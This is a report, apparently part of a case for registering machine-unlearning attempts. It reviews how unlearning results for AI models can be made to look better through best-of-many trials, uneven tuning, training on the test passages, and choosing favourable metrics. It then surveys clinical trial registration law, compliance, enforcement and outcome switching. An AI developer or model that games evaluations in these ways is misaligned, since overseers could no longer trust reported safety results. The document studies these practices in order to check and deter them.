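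The chart in *RepSelect* shows the average of the ten best trials out of 30. Sondej and colleagues picked those ten by the same measure that the chart displays, which they say makes every method look better than it should, so they drew a second chart from the median trial. In that chart, their own method kept most of its advantage, but most of the older methods had barely removed anything.

The median isn't obviously the fairer figure, because a wide search includes settings that any competent developer would discard. But readers could easily conclude that the older methods work reasonably well if they see only the ten best trials, or that they hardly work at all if they see only the median. Sondej and colleagues reported both figures and published their run logs, so readers can check the choice themselves.

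Researchers also need a rule for choosing among trials. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) warns that the choice of rule can change the ranking of methods, and avoids the problem by plotting the results for every setting, with a measurement every 25 training steps. This works well for a research paper, but a developer that wants to release a model eventually has to pick one trial.

Other researchers handle the choice in different ways:

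- *ShadowBench* (2026) trained each method at five learning rates for up to three passes through the data, which gives as many as 15 candidates. Its filter first required a candidate to stop naming the target when asked directly, then checked that the model still worked.
- *Learning What to Forget* (2026) chose trials automatically, with one exception. The top-scoring trial for a method named SatImp had not forgotten enough, so the researchers used the runner-up. They disclose this, and the decision seems sensible, but it shows that even an automatic rule can leave room for judgement.
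- *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) used 15 responses to choose a version of each model, then fixed the choice before running the full evaluation. This prevents the researchers from switching to another version when they see the final score.

Unlearning methods sometimes perform poorly because they were not tuned well. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, found that most benchmarks train every method with the same settings. With shared settings, many methods removed knowledge they should have kept along with the knowledge they were meant to remove. The strongest methods became much more selective after a separate search for the best settings for each method. Researchers could therefore make a new method look better by tuning it carefully and leaving its rivals on shared settings. They could do this without intending to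 mislead, since researchers usually know their own method best.

### The forget set

The *forget set* is the examples of what to remove that a developer gives the unlearning method. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose it. The paper's benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The task is to stop a model from reproducing 50 chosen works word for word, without affecting its ability to reproduce the others or answer questions about them.

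Choosing the examples is difficult because a song's words turn up in many kinds of text. Jha and colleagues found the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a computer program, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. They tried three automatic methods for searching the training data for relevant passages. They also tried a deliberately unrealistic approach, which gave the unlearning method the same passages the test would later use.

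With SimNPO, the three automatic searches reduced the number of passages that three models could reproduce by only 7% to 11% on average, while the unrealistic approach reduced it by 100%. A developer that knows the test questions can therefore get a perfect score by training on them, and someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the developer did so.

The forget set also interacts with the method. Jha and colleagues took the examples from one of the searches and gave exactly the same ones to three methods:

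| Method | Reduction in works to forget | Reduction in works to keep |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |

UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs, has excellent results in the first column, but the second column shows that it suppressed most of the songs and books that the model should have been able to reproduce. None of the combinations that Jha and colleagues tested removed the chosen works cleanly. Stopping a model from reciting lyrics is a narrower goal than removing dangerous knowledge, so these percentages may not apply to biology. The dependence on the forget set probably does apply, since developers have to choose their examples in biology too.

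Results also depend on which test of general ability is chosen. When Jha and colleagues applied SimNPO to Llama-3.1-8B using the test passages, the model's score fell by 37.6 points on a reasoning benchmark but rose by 3.7 on a coding benchmark. A developer that reported only the coding result could say that unlearning had done no harm.

### The measure of forgetting

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) mainly tested whether unlearning methods that worked in one situation would work in another. It compared 23 methods on image classifiers in six scenarios, using 11 measures. A method named SSD was almost perfect at forgetting an entire class of images, with an overall accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 84.2% for a model retrained without that class. When SSD was used to forget 1,000 images scattered across all classes, overall accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 92.9% for a model retrained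 without those images.

The evaluation used the settings from each method's original paper, so some methods might have done better with more tuning. But a developer who used the published settings would have the same problem.

Even within one scenario, similar-sounding measures gave opposite results. Several estimated the share of forgotten images that an observer would judge the model never to have seen. For another method, SalUn, this share was 99.3% when the observer looked at the model's confidence and 0% when the observer looked at whether its answers were correct. A model retrained without those images got 13.7% and 6.6% respectively, so SalUn's 99.3% is far from the result of proper retraining, though it would look like a success on its own.

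Language models have the same problem. A common measure, ROUGE, counts how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 30 models that had learned a set of facts and 30 that had not. About 79% of the time, ROUGE gave a randomly chosen model from the first group a higher score than one from the second. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but a rather weak basis for certifying that knowledge has gone.

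A response can also score low and still contain the correct answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of a question about what language an invented author usually writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the response still contained the correct answer, "English". The language of the question matters too, because knowledge that a developer removes in one language may remain available in another, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

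*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* says studies are hard to compare because they lack a common evaluation standard. A standard would help, but it would have to cover the seeds, settings, forget set and retraining as well as the test questions. Otherwise developers could still choose whichever options gave the best results.

### Evidence of hidden failures

These studies show that a developer would have very different results to choose from, but none documents a developer hiding failed unlearning attempts. In several, the researchers chose among their own results, but they disclosed how they did so. Most of the experiments used academic methods and fairly small open models, so they provide little evidence about how large companies report their work.

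The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody hides failures, because outsiders rarely have anything to check. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers and found that 15 provided no code for their experiments. Half of the rest gave only partial instructions for running it. But researchers may leave out code because they are short of time or don't own it, so missing code isn't evidence of hidden failures.

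## What does the law on clinical trial registration require, and is it obeyed?

The duties in FDAAA fall mainly on a trial's sponsor, the company, university or person that starts and controls it. Sponsors are better at registering trials than at publishing results. In 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, estimated that about 30% of the trials that were very probably required to report results had none on the public register. The FDA can fine a sponsor thousands of dollars a day for failing to report results, but it lists no fines.

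A law on unlearning attempts could easily go the same way, so the American one is worth going through in some detail.

### How the duty grew

The register existed before there was a duty to post results on it. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials* traces it to a 1997 law, the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act. The website, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. According to Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, its original purpose was to give the public readable information about available trials, particularly of experimental drugs for serious diseases. Patients looking for a trial to join need to know which trials are available, but have little use for the results of finished ones.

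Medical journal editors wanted a record of trials to expose selective publication. Their international committee's 2005 rule required researchers to register a trial by the time they enrolled the first patient. Journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, which is a serious threat to an academic who needs to publish, but not to a sponsor that would rather not publish a disappointing trial.

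After lorcainide, the painkiller rofecoxib became another case of harm from unreported results. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, report that evidence linked the drug to heart attacks as early as 2000, but the main publication of the trial left out findings on heart safety. The drug stayed on the market until 2004. FDAAA followed in 2007, after further scandals over antidepressants, and its reporting requirements took effect in stages. *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency* dates the first basic results database to September 2008.

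For years it was unclear which trials the Act covered. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) says that competing interpretations made it hard for outsiders to check compliance. The US health department settled most of the questions in its Final Rule, detailed regulations that it published in 2016 and that took effect in January 2017. The first results under the Final Rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed the Act.

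### What a sponsor has to do

The Act applies to "applicable clinical trials", in which researchers give people a treatment or use a device on them, rather than only observing them, and the FDA regulates the product. The trial must also have at least one site in the United States, run under an FDA permit for experimental products, or use a product made in the United States and exported for research.

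The Act exempts Phase 1 trials, which are usually the first small safety tests of a drug in people, and feasibility studies of medical devices. It also doesn't cover observational studies or trials of behavioural treatments. The register held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, but most were registered voluntarily or under some other rule. Califf and colleagues report a preliminary FDA analysis in which fewer than 15% of the studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to fall under the Act.

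Suppose a company enrols the first patient in a Phase 2 drug trial on 1 March 2027. The Act gives it 21 days to register the trial, until 22 March, though the journal editors would want the registration by 1 March. Three weeks makes little difference in a trial that lasts for years, but it would be far too long for unlearning, because a developer could finish many runs in that time and register only the promising ones.

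The company measures its primary outcome in the last patient on 1 June 2028. This is the trial's primary completion date, and the results are due within a year, by 1 June 2029. The deadline applies even if the drug failed and the company has abandoned it. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the register, checks the quality of the submission before accepting it.

The company can postpone reporting results for up to two years if it certifies before the deadline that it is seeking approval for a new drug or a new use of an old one. It can also ask for an extension for "good cause", or for a waiver.

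When a company applies to sell the drug, it must certify to the FDA that it has met the registration and reporting requirements. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) counts a missing or knowingly false certification as a separate violation. This requirement is the part of the Act most similar to the weaker, certificate-only form of the unlearning proposal.

If the company misses the deadline, the FDA can send a pre-notice asking it to correct the problem voluntarily. If the company does nothing, the FDA can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, which gives it 30 days to comply. If it still hasn't complied after that, it faces fines.

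Congress set the maximum fine at $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues after the 30-day grace period. HHS, the health department, adjusts both amounts for inflation, and in January 2026 it raised them from $14,724 to $15,107. They will stay there for now because, as Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains, a government shutdown stopped officials from publishing the inflation figure needed for another increase. At the current rate, a company that ignored a notice for a year after the grace period could owe about $5.5 million for one trial.

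Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial Results* (2026) mentions that the government can also withhold grants, which would probably worry a university more than a drug company. The FDA says that a violation could also lead to an injunction or criminal prosecution.

The Act helpfully makes sponsors responsible for their own entries. As DeVito and colleagues read it, a sponsor that makes its trial look overdue by entering the wrong completion date has still broken the law. Outsiders can therefore judge compliance from the public entries without first proving them correct.

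### How many trials report results

In September 2019, DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole register, which then held 316,342 studies. They removed the studies that the Act didn't cover, those whose results were not yet due, and 666 with official permission to report late. That left 4,209 trials whose results were due.

Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of these trials on time (40.9%) and another 964 late, which brought the total with any results to 63.8%. Much of the lateness was fairly mild, since the median trial took 424 days to report, 59 days over the limit. The more serious problem is the remaining 1,523 trials, which had no results. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

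Some sponsors did far better than others. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. However, once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely than other sponsors' trials to stay unreported. The odds of reporting on time for sponsors with the most trials were about twelve times those for sponsors with the fewest. The US government did worst, reporting only 31.4% of its own trials on time, though it had fewer than 200.

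Later evidence from publicly funded research looks similar. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires every trial it pays for to register and report results, including Phase 1 trials. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that researchers registered up to 16–18% of NIH-funded trials late between 2019 and 2022, and posted only about half of the results on time. Government auditors criticised NIH for this in 2022. NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about possible violations to the institutions it funds, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies, procedures and staffing at US-based academic centers*.

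Unsurprisingly, researchers are better at registering trials than at reporting the results. They register at the start, when they are keen to begin and may need a registration number to publish later. Results are due long after the work has finished, when the team may have moved on and has nothing more to gain from a disappointing trial.

### Two counts for 2026

According to FDA (2026) figures, 29.6% of trials had no results. TranspariMED, which campaigns for sponsors to publish trial results, reports that an independent tracker put the share at 21.5% (*FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*, 2026). The tracker is presumably the one that DeVito and colleagues set up at Oxford, which the university's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science still updates every week (*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*).

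The gap of eight percentage points probably arises because the two counts cover different trials. TranspariMED blames the drafting of the Act, which forces the FDA to check each trial's files to find out whether the Act covers it. Some of that information is confidential. For instance, the register doesn't show whether a trial is part of an application for a new drug, though the FDA can look this up. When a trial's status depended on that fact, DeVito and colleagues left it out of their count to avoid wrongly accusing anyone.

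But the FDA doesn't seem to have looked up each answer for its estimate. It told the magazine Undark that it had searched the register for trials that the Act probably covered and that had no results more than a year after primary completion. That search could include trials with permission to report late, which the Oxford method removes. If the FDA didn't remove them some other way, its figure would be too high.

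Older trials may also explain some of the gap. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the Act's reporting duty extended to trials from 2007 to 2017. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* noted afterwards that the Oxford tracker did not yet account for the ruling. The FDA may have included these trials, but King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the agency never said which years it had examined. Without knowing the years, outsiders can't work out how much each difference contributes to the gap.

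Both figures are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019. Califf and colleagues say that companies are improving every year, and that universities are too but still lag behind. Some of the fall would have happened even if sponsors had not become more punctual, because results that were due in 2018 and reported in 2024 no longer count as missing. The share of recent trials that reported results on time would be a better guide to current behaviour.

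The disagreement also shows why clear definitions matter. Medicine has official phases, permits and completion dates, yet two competent groups still get noticeably different counts of overdue trials. Compliance would be much harder to check under a law that exempted "exploratory" unlearning without defining the term exactly.

### Registering after the trial has started

A late registration makes a trial's existence public, but it doesn't prove that the sponsor chose the primary outcome before seeing any data. Trinquart and colleagues combined 40 earlier studies to see how often researchers registered trials in advance. Those studies covered 8,773 published randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance.

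Researchers had registered an estimated 53% of the trials at some point. Twenty-four of the studies, covering 5,529 trials, also recorded when registration happened. In this group, researchers had registered only 20% of the trials in advance, and about two thirds of the registered trials were registered late.

The picture was improving. The share on a register rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, and the share registered in advance rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. Results also varied enormously between studies, with advance registration ranging from 4% to 90%. (Trinquart and colleagues mention that they did not register a protocol for their own review.)

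These figures don't measure compliance with FDAAA, because many of the trials were outside its scope. The sample included trials of psychotherapy and physical therapy, and trials from Latin America. For most of them, the journal editors' rule was probably the only pressure to register, and it binds only the committee's member journals. The review also covered only published trials, so it missed any that researchers neither registered nor published.

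Registration rates look much higher for trials that the FDA itself examines. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration, publication, and outcome reporting* looked at the 183 trials that supported the approval of new heart and diabetes drugs between 2005 and 2014. Companies had registered 73 of the 105 trials from before the Act (70%) and all 78 from after it.

The 100% figure is unlikely to hold everywhere, because these companies needed the FDA's approval and were submitting the trials as evidence, which gave them a strong reason to keep their paperwork in order. It also excludes drugs that failed and never reached an application. Still, it suggests that sponsors register reliably when they want something from the body that checks registration. Regulators could create the same incentive for an unlearning register by refusing to consider a certificate for an unregistered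 attempt.

### Enforcement by the FDA

When DeVito and colleagues published their count, they found no public record of the FDA enforcing the Final Rule. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. An FDA official had told them in May 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance and focused on high-risk trials, repeat offenders and sponsors that might be breaking other rules too.

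The FDA issued its first formal notice in April 2021. By July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight notices, addressed to five companies, two doctors and a foundation, and no fines. The FDA uses milder pre-notices more often. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) count 232 of them since 2013, which is still fewer than twenty a year.

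The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines formally petitioned the FDA to do more. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, saying it was free to decide when to impose them.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or might not have passed the quality check. It asked for voluntary compliance, and the messages were not formal notices. According to the agency, this was its first broad email campaign aimed at particular sponsors, and it chose automated emails because reviewing each case would have taken far more work. TranspariMED says that most of the institutions had never before heard from the FDA about their duties.

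The FDA has continued to take formal action at the same pace as before. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, says the agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. If both letters were formal notices, the total number of notices is now ten.

### Why sponsors don't report

The best way to enforce the law depends on why sponsors break it. Marty Makary, FDA commissioner when the messages went out, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Lawyers who advise sponsors mostly disagree. Wicks and Clissold accept that a few sponsors may hide results on purpose, but in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who should report. Sometimes the sponsor has gone out of business and nobody is left to report the results.

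Two lawyers at another firm told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that sponsors may not know about the duty because they think of publishing in a journal, not in a separate register. Califf and colleagues cite interviews in which trial staff complained mainly of confusion about the requirements and the submission process. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) lists slow data cleaning and poor coordination between sponsors and the hospitals that run their trials as further causes.

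The Oxford data fit the innocent explanation, carelessness, fairly well, although sponsors' lawyers have an obvious reason to prefer it. The sponsors with the most trials, and presumably the most compliance staff, reported far more often than the smallest sponsors. Carelessness can also be selective, since a busy team may write up a success and keep putting off a failure without anyone deciding to hide it. The register alone can't show whether the missing results were worse than the published ones.

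### Do reminders work?

Some experts on trial transparency want the FDA to penalize violators, not just send reminders. TranspariMED quotes two who spoke to the New York Times. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition for fines, worried that the March messages might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to "just drop the hammer on this". DeVito and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines and other sanctions.

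TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expected the messages to get hundreds of missing results reported, because similar nudges had worked in Europe. He also thought they would make later enforcement easier by leaving FDA staff fewer doubtful trials to review by hand. TranspariMED isn't neutral, since it had recommended this approach to the FDA.

Some evidence supports his view. Califf and colleagues call the FDA's step-by-step notices "very effective" for the trials that received them, but they give no figure, and the FDA chose those trials. UAEM, the group behind the petition, contacted universities about missing results after a critical report in 2019 and later found that the universities' reporting had improved. Without a comparison group, it's hard to know how much of that improvement would have happened anyway.

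The FDA's mailing could provide better evidence. TranspariMED planned to request the list of recipients under freedom of information law and check how many had since published. By early December 2026, eight months after the emails went out, neither organization appears to have released a count. A rise in reporting alone wouldn't show that the emails caused it. The FDA would have learned more if it had randomly split the recipients into two groups, emailed one group a few months before the other, and compared their reporting in between.

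Reminders and fines may also work on different sponsors. A reminder should be enough for a university that didn't know it had to report results, but it won't move a company that has decided to keep a result private, and sponsors may learn to ignore repeated reminders if no penalty follows. Large fines would fall hardest on small sponsors, which have the worst record. The maximum of $15,107 a day would be trivial for a big drug company but ruinous for a doctor running a trial alone.

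Regulators can also send reminders only about attempts they know of, a limit that matters for unlearning. The FDA could write to 2,200 sponsors because their trials were already on the register, with completion dates.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Compliance has also been a problem in the European Union. DeVito and colleagues cite a 2018 study that put compliance at 49.5% under the EU's earlier rules, which applied to all trials of medicines in Europe since 2004. A new Clinical Trials Regulation took effect in 2022. Its Article 37 requires sponsors to submit a scientific summary and a lay summary to a central database, CTIS, normally within a year of the trial's end.

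The first study of compliance with the new duty found that fewer than half of the Phase 2 to Phase 4 trials that were required to report results had fully complied on time. According to Clinical Leader (2026), some of the others had no scientific summary. Others had a summary with no participant numbers or no data on the primary outcome, or one in which the sponsor had blacked out the data. Some lacked only the summary for laypeople, a much smaller failing, so "fewer than half" makes the scientific record sound somewhat worse than it is.

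National figures can be much worse for public research. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that French public-sector sponsors had posted results within three years for only 21% of the trials they completed in 2021, compared with 69% for the private sector. Companies also did better than universities in the American data. This is mildly encouraging, since a similar duty for unlearning attempts would fall mainly on AI companies. But drug companies have decades of practice dealing with a regulator that can refuse to let them sell their products.

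On 15 June 2026, twenty health groups wrote to the board of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs CTIS. Their letter, which Formindep (2026) has published, complained that a register with no quality checks leaves gaps in the evidence and makes compliance hard to track. The reply came within three weeks. In the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter from Health Action International* (2026), the chair of the board described several steps:

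- CTIS now sends sponsors email notifications as well as alerts inside the system.
- National regulators can track whether sponsors have submitted results on time in each member state.
- Quarterly public reports will give the number of trials with results by the end of 2026.

The EMA maintains the database, but member states authorise and supervise trials, and only their regulators can punish a sponsor. TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* says regulators in every member state now have the legal power to do so, and asks when the first will fine a company under the new rules. Prescrire says fines are rare.

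Reminders from European regulators have worked before. In their letter, the health groups credit pressure from the EMA and some national regulators with raising reporting rates in the older database, and the EMA also calls those measures successful in its reply, though neither gives figures. When TranspariMED asked national regulators in ten member states what they were doing, it praised some as "remarkably successful" but said that four seemed to be doing little or nothing, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

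TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* welcomes the EMA's quick response but notes that the public can't yet see which sponsors have complied, and that nobody systematically checks what they upload. The United States spends up to $14.5 million a year on such checks, and American sponsors often need several rounds of corrections before their results meet the standard. Without checks, a sponsor can satisfy an email reminder by uploading a nearly empty document. An unlearning register would also need a budget for checks, since a developer could file a page saying only that the attempt was "unsuccessful".

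The United Kingdom was late to make reporting a legal duty. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, 1,468 trials from leading universities were past the usual deadline and had no results on the American register. Only four counted as breaches of FDAAA, although the court ruling on older trials would probably have added more. For the rest, neither British nor EU law required the universities to post results there. Some of the trials' results may have appeared in journals, but the study shows that a high compliance rate can mean little when a law covers few trials.

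UK regulations that came into force on 28 April 2026 require sponsors to register trials of medicines and to publish a summary of the results within 12 months of a trial's end. A trial that ended on the day they took effect has until April 2027 to report, so it is too early to say whether sponsors will obey the rules.

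## Did registration stop failed trials from being buried and outcomes from being switched?

Drug companies now publish more of their failed trials than they did before registration was required, probably in part because of registration. There is no clear sign that outcome switching has declined. In about a third of trials, the primary outcome in the published report differs in some way from the planned one, and researchers rarely mention the change.

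### Finding buried trials in the FDA's files

Buried trials are hard to count, because people outside the company may not know that a trial took place. The FDA's files partly solve this problem. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the agency the results of all its Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, including the failures. The agency receives each trial's protocol before the trial starts, so it knows which primary outcome the company chose, and its reviewers judge the trial by that outcome. The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. Researchers can take the list of trials from a review, search the journals for each one and compare the published results with the FDA's.

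The files are far more complete than the journals, but they have gaps. They leave out drugs that companies abandoned before seeking approval, and *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) mentions evidence that some companies were selective in what they sent to regulators. The FDA also doesn't always release everything it holds. When researchers asked for data on 47 antidepressant trials, the agency withheld relevant data from nine, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit.

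In *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008) used the FDA's files to check 164 trials that supported 33 new drug applications approved in 2001 or 2002. Five years later, 78% of the trials had been published. The odds of publication were nearly five times higher for trials with favourable results. The files also contained 43 primary outcomes that did not favour the drug, and the published papers omitted 20 of them. Nine overall conclusions changed between the FDA's review and the journal article, all in the drug's favour.

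### Antidepressants before and after registration

In the best-known study of this kind, from 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 trials of twelve antidepressants. As McGauran and colleagues report, the FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. The FDA considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Companies left 22 of these unpublished, presented 11 as positive, and published only three as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive.

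Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer drugs. They call a trial's reporting transparent if the published conclusion agrees with the FDA's. They also compare effect sizes, which here means how much more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo, measured in standard deviations. (Their figures for the older drugs include a slight recount, with 37 negative trials instead of 36.)

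| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1987–2002 | 2008–2013 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials reported transparently | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The inflation halved in absolute terms, but the newer drugs also had smaller effects, so the relative improvement was more modest. Journals exaggerated the benefit by about 32% for the older drugs and 21% for the newer ones.

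The gap disappears when the analysis includes only the doses the FDA clearly approved, where both sources give 0.33. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, and including only those doses leaves out many of the results that companies had a reason to hide.

All the inflation came from two of the four drugs, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. Turner and colleagues found no misleading reports on the other two, both approved in 2013.

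Eight of the newer negative trials were not reported transparently. Six never appeared in a journal. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a paper that combined them. Neither had found a significant benefit by itself. The combined paper departed from the planned method of handling patients who dropped out and reported a significant result in its abstract. The separate, non-significant results did not appear until the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the FDA's figures for the planned outcome, the benefit was not significant.

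### How much credit registration deserves

Turner and colleagues' table of all 30 trials lists no public registry number for any of the six unpublished trials. Five of those six tested vilazodone, and the two successful vilazodone trials do have numbers. Journals published all 22 trials that have a number, at least in some form, but only two of the eight that don't. Researchers transparently reported six of the eight negative trials with a number and one of the seven without.

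Timing may explain much of this apparently strong evidence for registration. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, combined the 74 older trials with 31 trials of newer drugs and checked when each one ended. Every negative trial that stayed unpublished, presumably including the vilazodone trials, had ended before 2004. Companies published all 25 trials that ended in 2004 or later, including nine negative ones.

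The unpublished trials therefore ended before the journal editors' rule and before FDAAA, when companies had less reason to register trials or to publish failed ones. Some researchers may also have registered a trial only because they needed a registration number to publish in a journal, so registration wasn't what led them to publish. The law required registration for only 14 of the 25 later trials, yet all 25 were published.

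Antidepressant makers also faced other pressures. McGauran and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused GlaxoSmithKline of concealing negative results about paroxetine in children. The company had published one of at least five trials. As part of the settlement, it agreed to post summaries of its later trials online. Turner's 2008 study also drew attention to the problem, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without new rules.

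The newer trials also had about three times as many patients, with a median of 440 compared with 148. A company would find it harder to keep quiet about a large trial, so size may account for some of the improvement. The numbers are also small, so the estimate is imprecise. After allowing for whether a trial succeeded, Turner and colleagues estimate that the odds of transparent reporting were 6.6 times higher for the newer trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 26.4. Their study covers one class of drug and does not examine side effects.

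Other drugs show a similar trend. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* (Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim, 2022) cites the study of new heart and diabetes drugs whose makers registered every trial after the Act. The share of published trials that were reported transparently rose from 84% for trials before the Act to 97% for trials after it. However, Turner and colleagues point out that this study included only "pivotal" trials, and trials often get that label after they have succeeded.

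Registered trials can still go unpublished. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* followed 544 registered malaria trials and found reports of any kind for only 70%. Some of the others may never have finished. But registration leaves a record of the trial, so people who need the results know what to ask for.

The antidepressant reboxetine shows why that matters. The German institute that assesses treatments for the country's public health insurers, where McGauran and colleagues work, knew of 16 reboxetine trials with at least 4,600 patients. It could analyse data on only about 1,600 of those patients because the manufacturer, Pfizer, refused to provide the rest, so it declined to draw any conclusion about the drug. After the refusal became widely known, Pfizer handed over most of the missing reports, and the institute concluded that they did not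 prove any benefit. Another company had also withheld reports on mirtazapine, but those did not change the institute's conclusion. A regulator that knew of twenty unlearning attempts but had results for only one could likewise refuse to decide until it saw the others.

### How often researchers switch outcomes

A published trial can still be misleading. De Vries and colleagues found that companies had published 25 of 52 negative antidepressant trials, but ten of those 25 looked positive because the authors had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one. In several other papers, the authors reported a non-significant result but still concluded that the drug worked. Only four of the 77 published trials had reports that plainly stated the drug had done no better than a placebo.

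Nobody could have identified those ten switched trials without the FDA's files. A public registry lets outsiders check for switched outcomes in trials that the FDA never reviews. For instance, one team registered sharpness of vision at six months as its primary outcome, then published the share of patients who became short-sighted within three years.

That example comes from *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles that compared plans with published reports, almost all of them in medicine. Seventy of the articles checked primary outcomes, in a total of 6,314 studies. The review estimates that, on average, 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% have one in a secondary outcome. Individual fields vary much more, and another survey of primary outcomes could plausibly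 find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%.

The rate has not obviously changed. An earlier review, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, found a median of 31% across 27 surveys. The 2023 review detected no trend by publication year, though this is a weak test because an article may cover much older trials. Its literature search ended in December 2019, but Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a similar rate in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, with discrepancies in 26.7% of 285 trials on digestive and liver diseases published between 2017 and 2021. The most common discrepancy was a change in when the outcome was measured.

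Many of these changes probably come from carelessness or a sensible change of plan, rather than an attempt to rescue a failed trial. According to the 2023 review, about half to two thirds of discrepancies favoured statistically significant results. However, trials with a discrepancy were no more likely to have a significant result than trials without one. Only 4% to 19% of the studies with a discrepancy disclosed one, so someone who reads only the paper can't tell a sensible change from a self-serving one.

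Researchers can also edit the registry entry. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* looked at 122 trials of COVID-19 drugs. Primary outcomes changed in 71% of them between the first and last versions of the entry, but in only 7% between the last version and the published paper. Anyone who compared the papers with only the last version would have concluded that they almost always followed the plan.

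Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, traced edits to the registry entries of 54 trials using the old versions that ClinicalTrials.gov keeps. In 48% of the trials, researchers had made a major change to a primary outcome, such as adding, removing or redefining one. Of the 51 trials with any substantive change, 61% had changes recorded after researchers finished collecting data on the primary outcome, and 37% had changes recorded after they published their results. In about 90% of these trials, researchers did not disclose the changes in either the registry or the paper.

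Some of these edits were harmless. The most common kind made a definition clearer or more specific, and the register's quality checks may have prompted a few. Judging how much an edit matters is also partly subjective, since the two reviewers initially agreed on only 74% of trials. They could judge the edits only because the register kept its old entries.

### An attempt to correct the record

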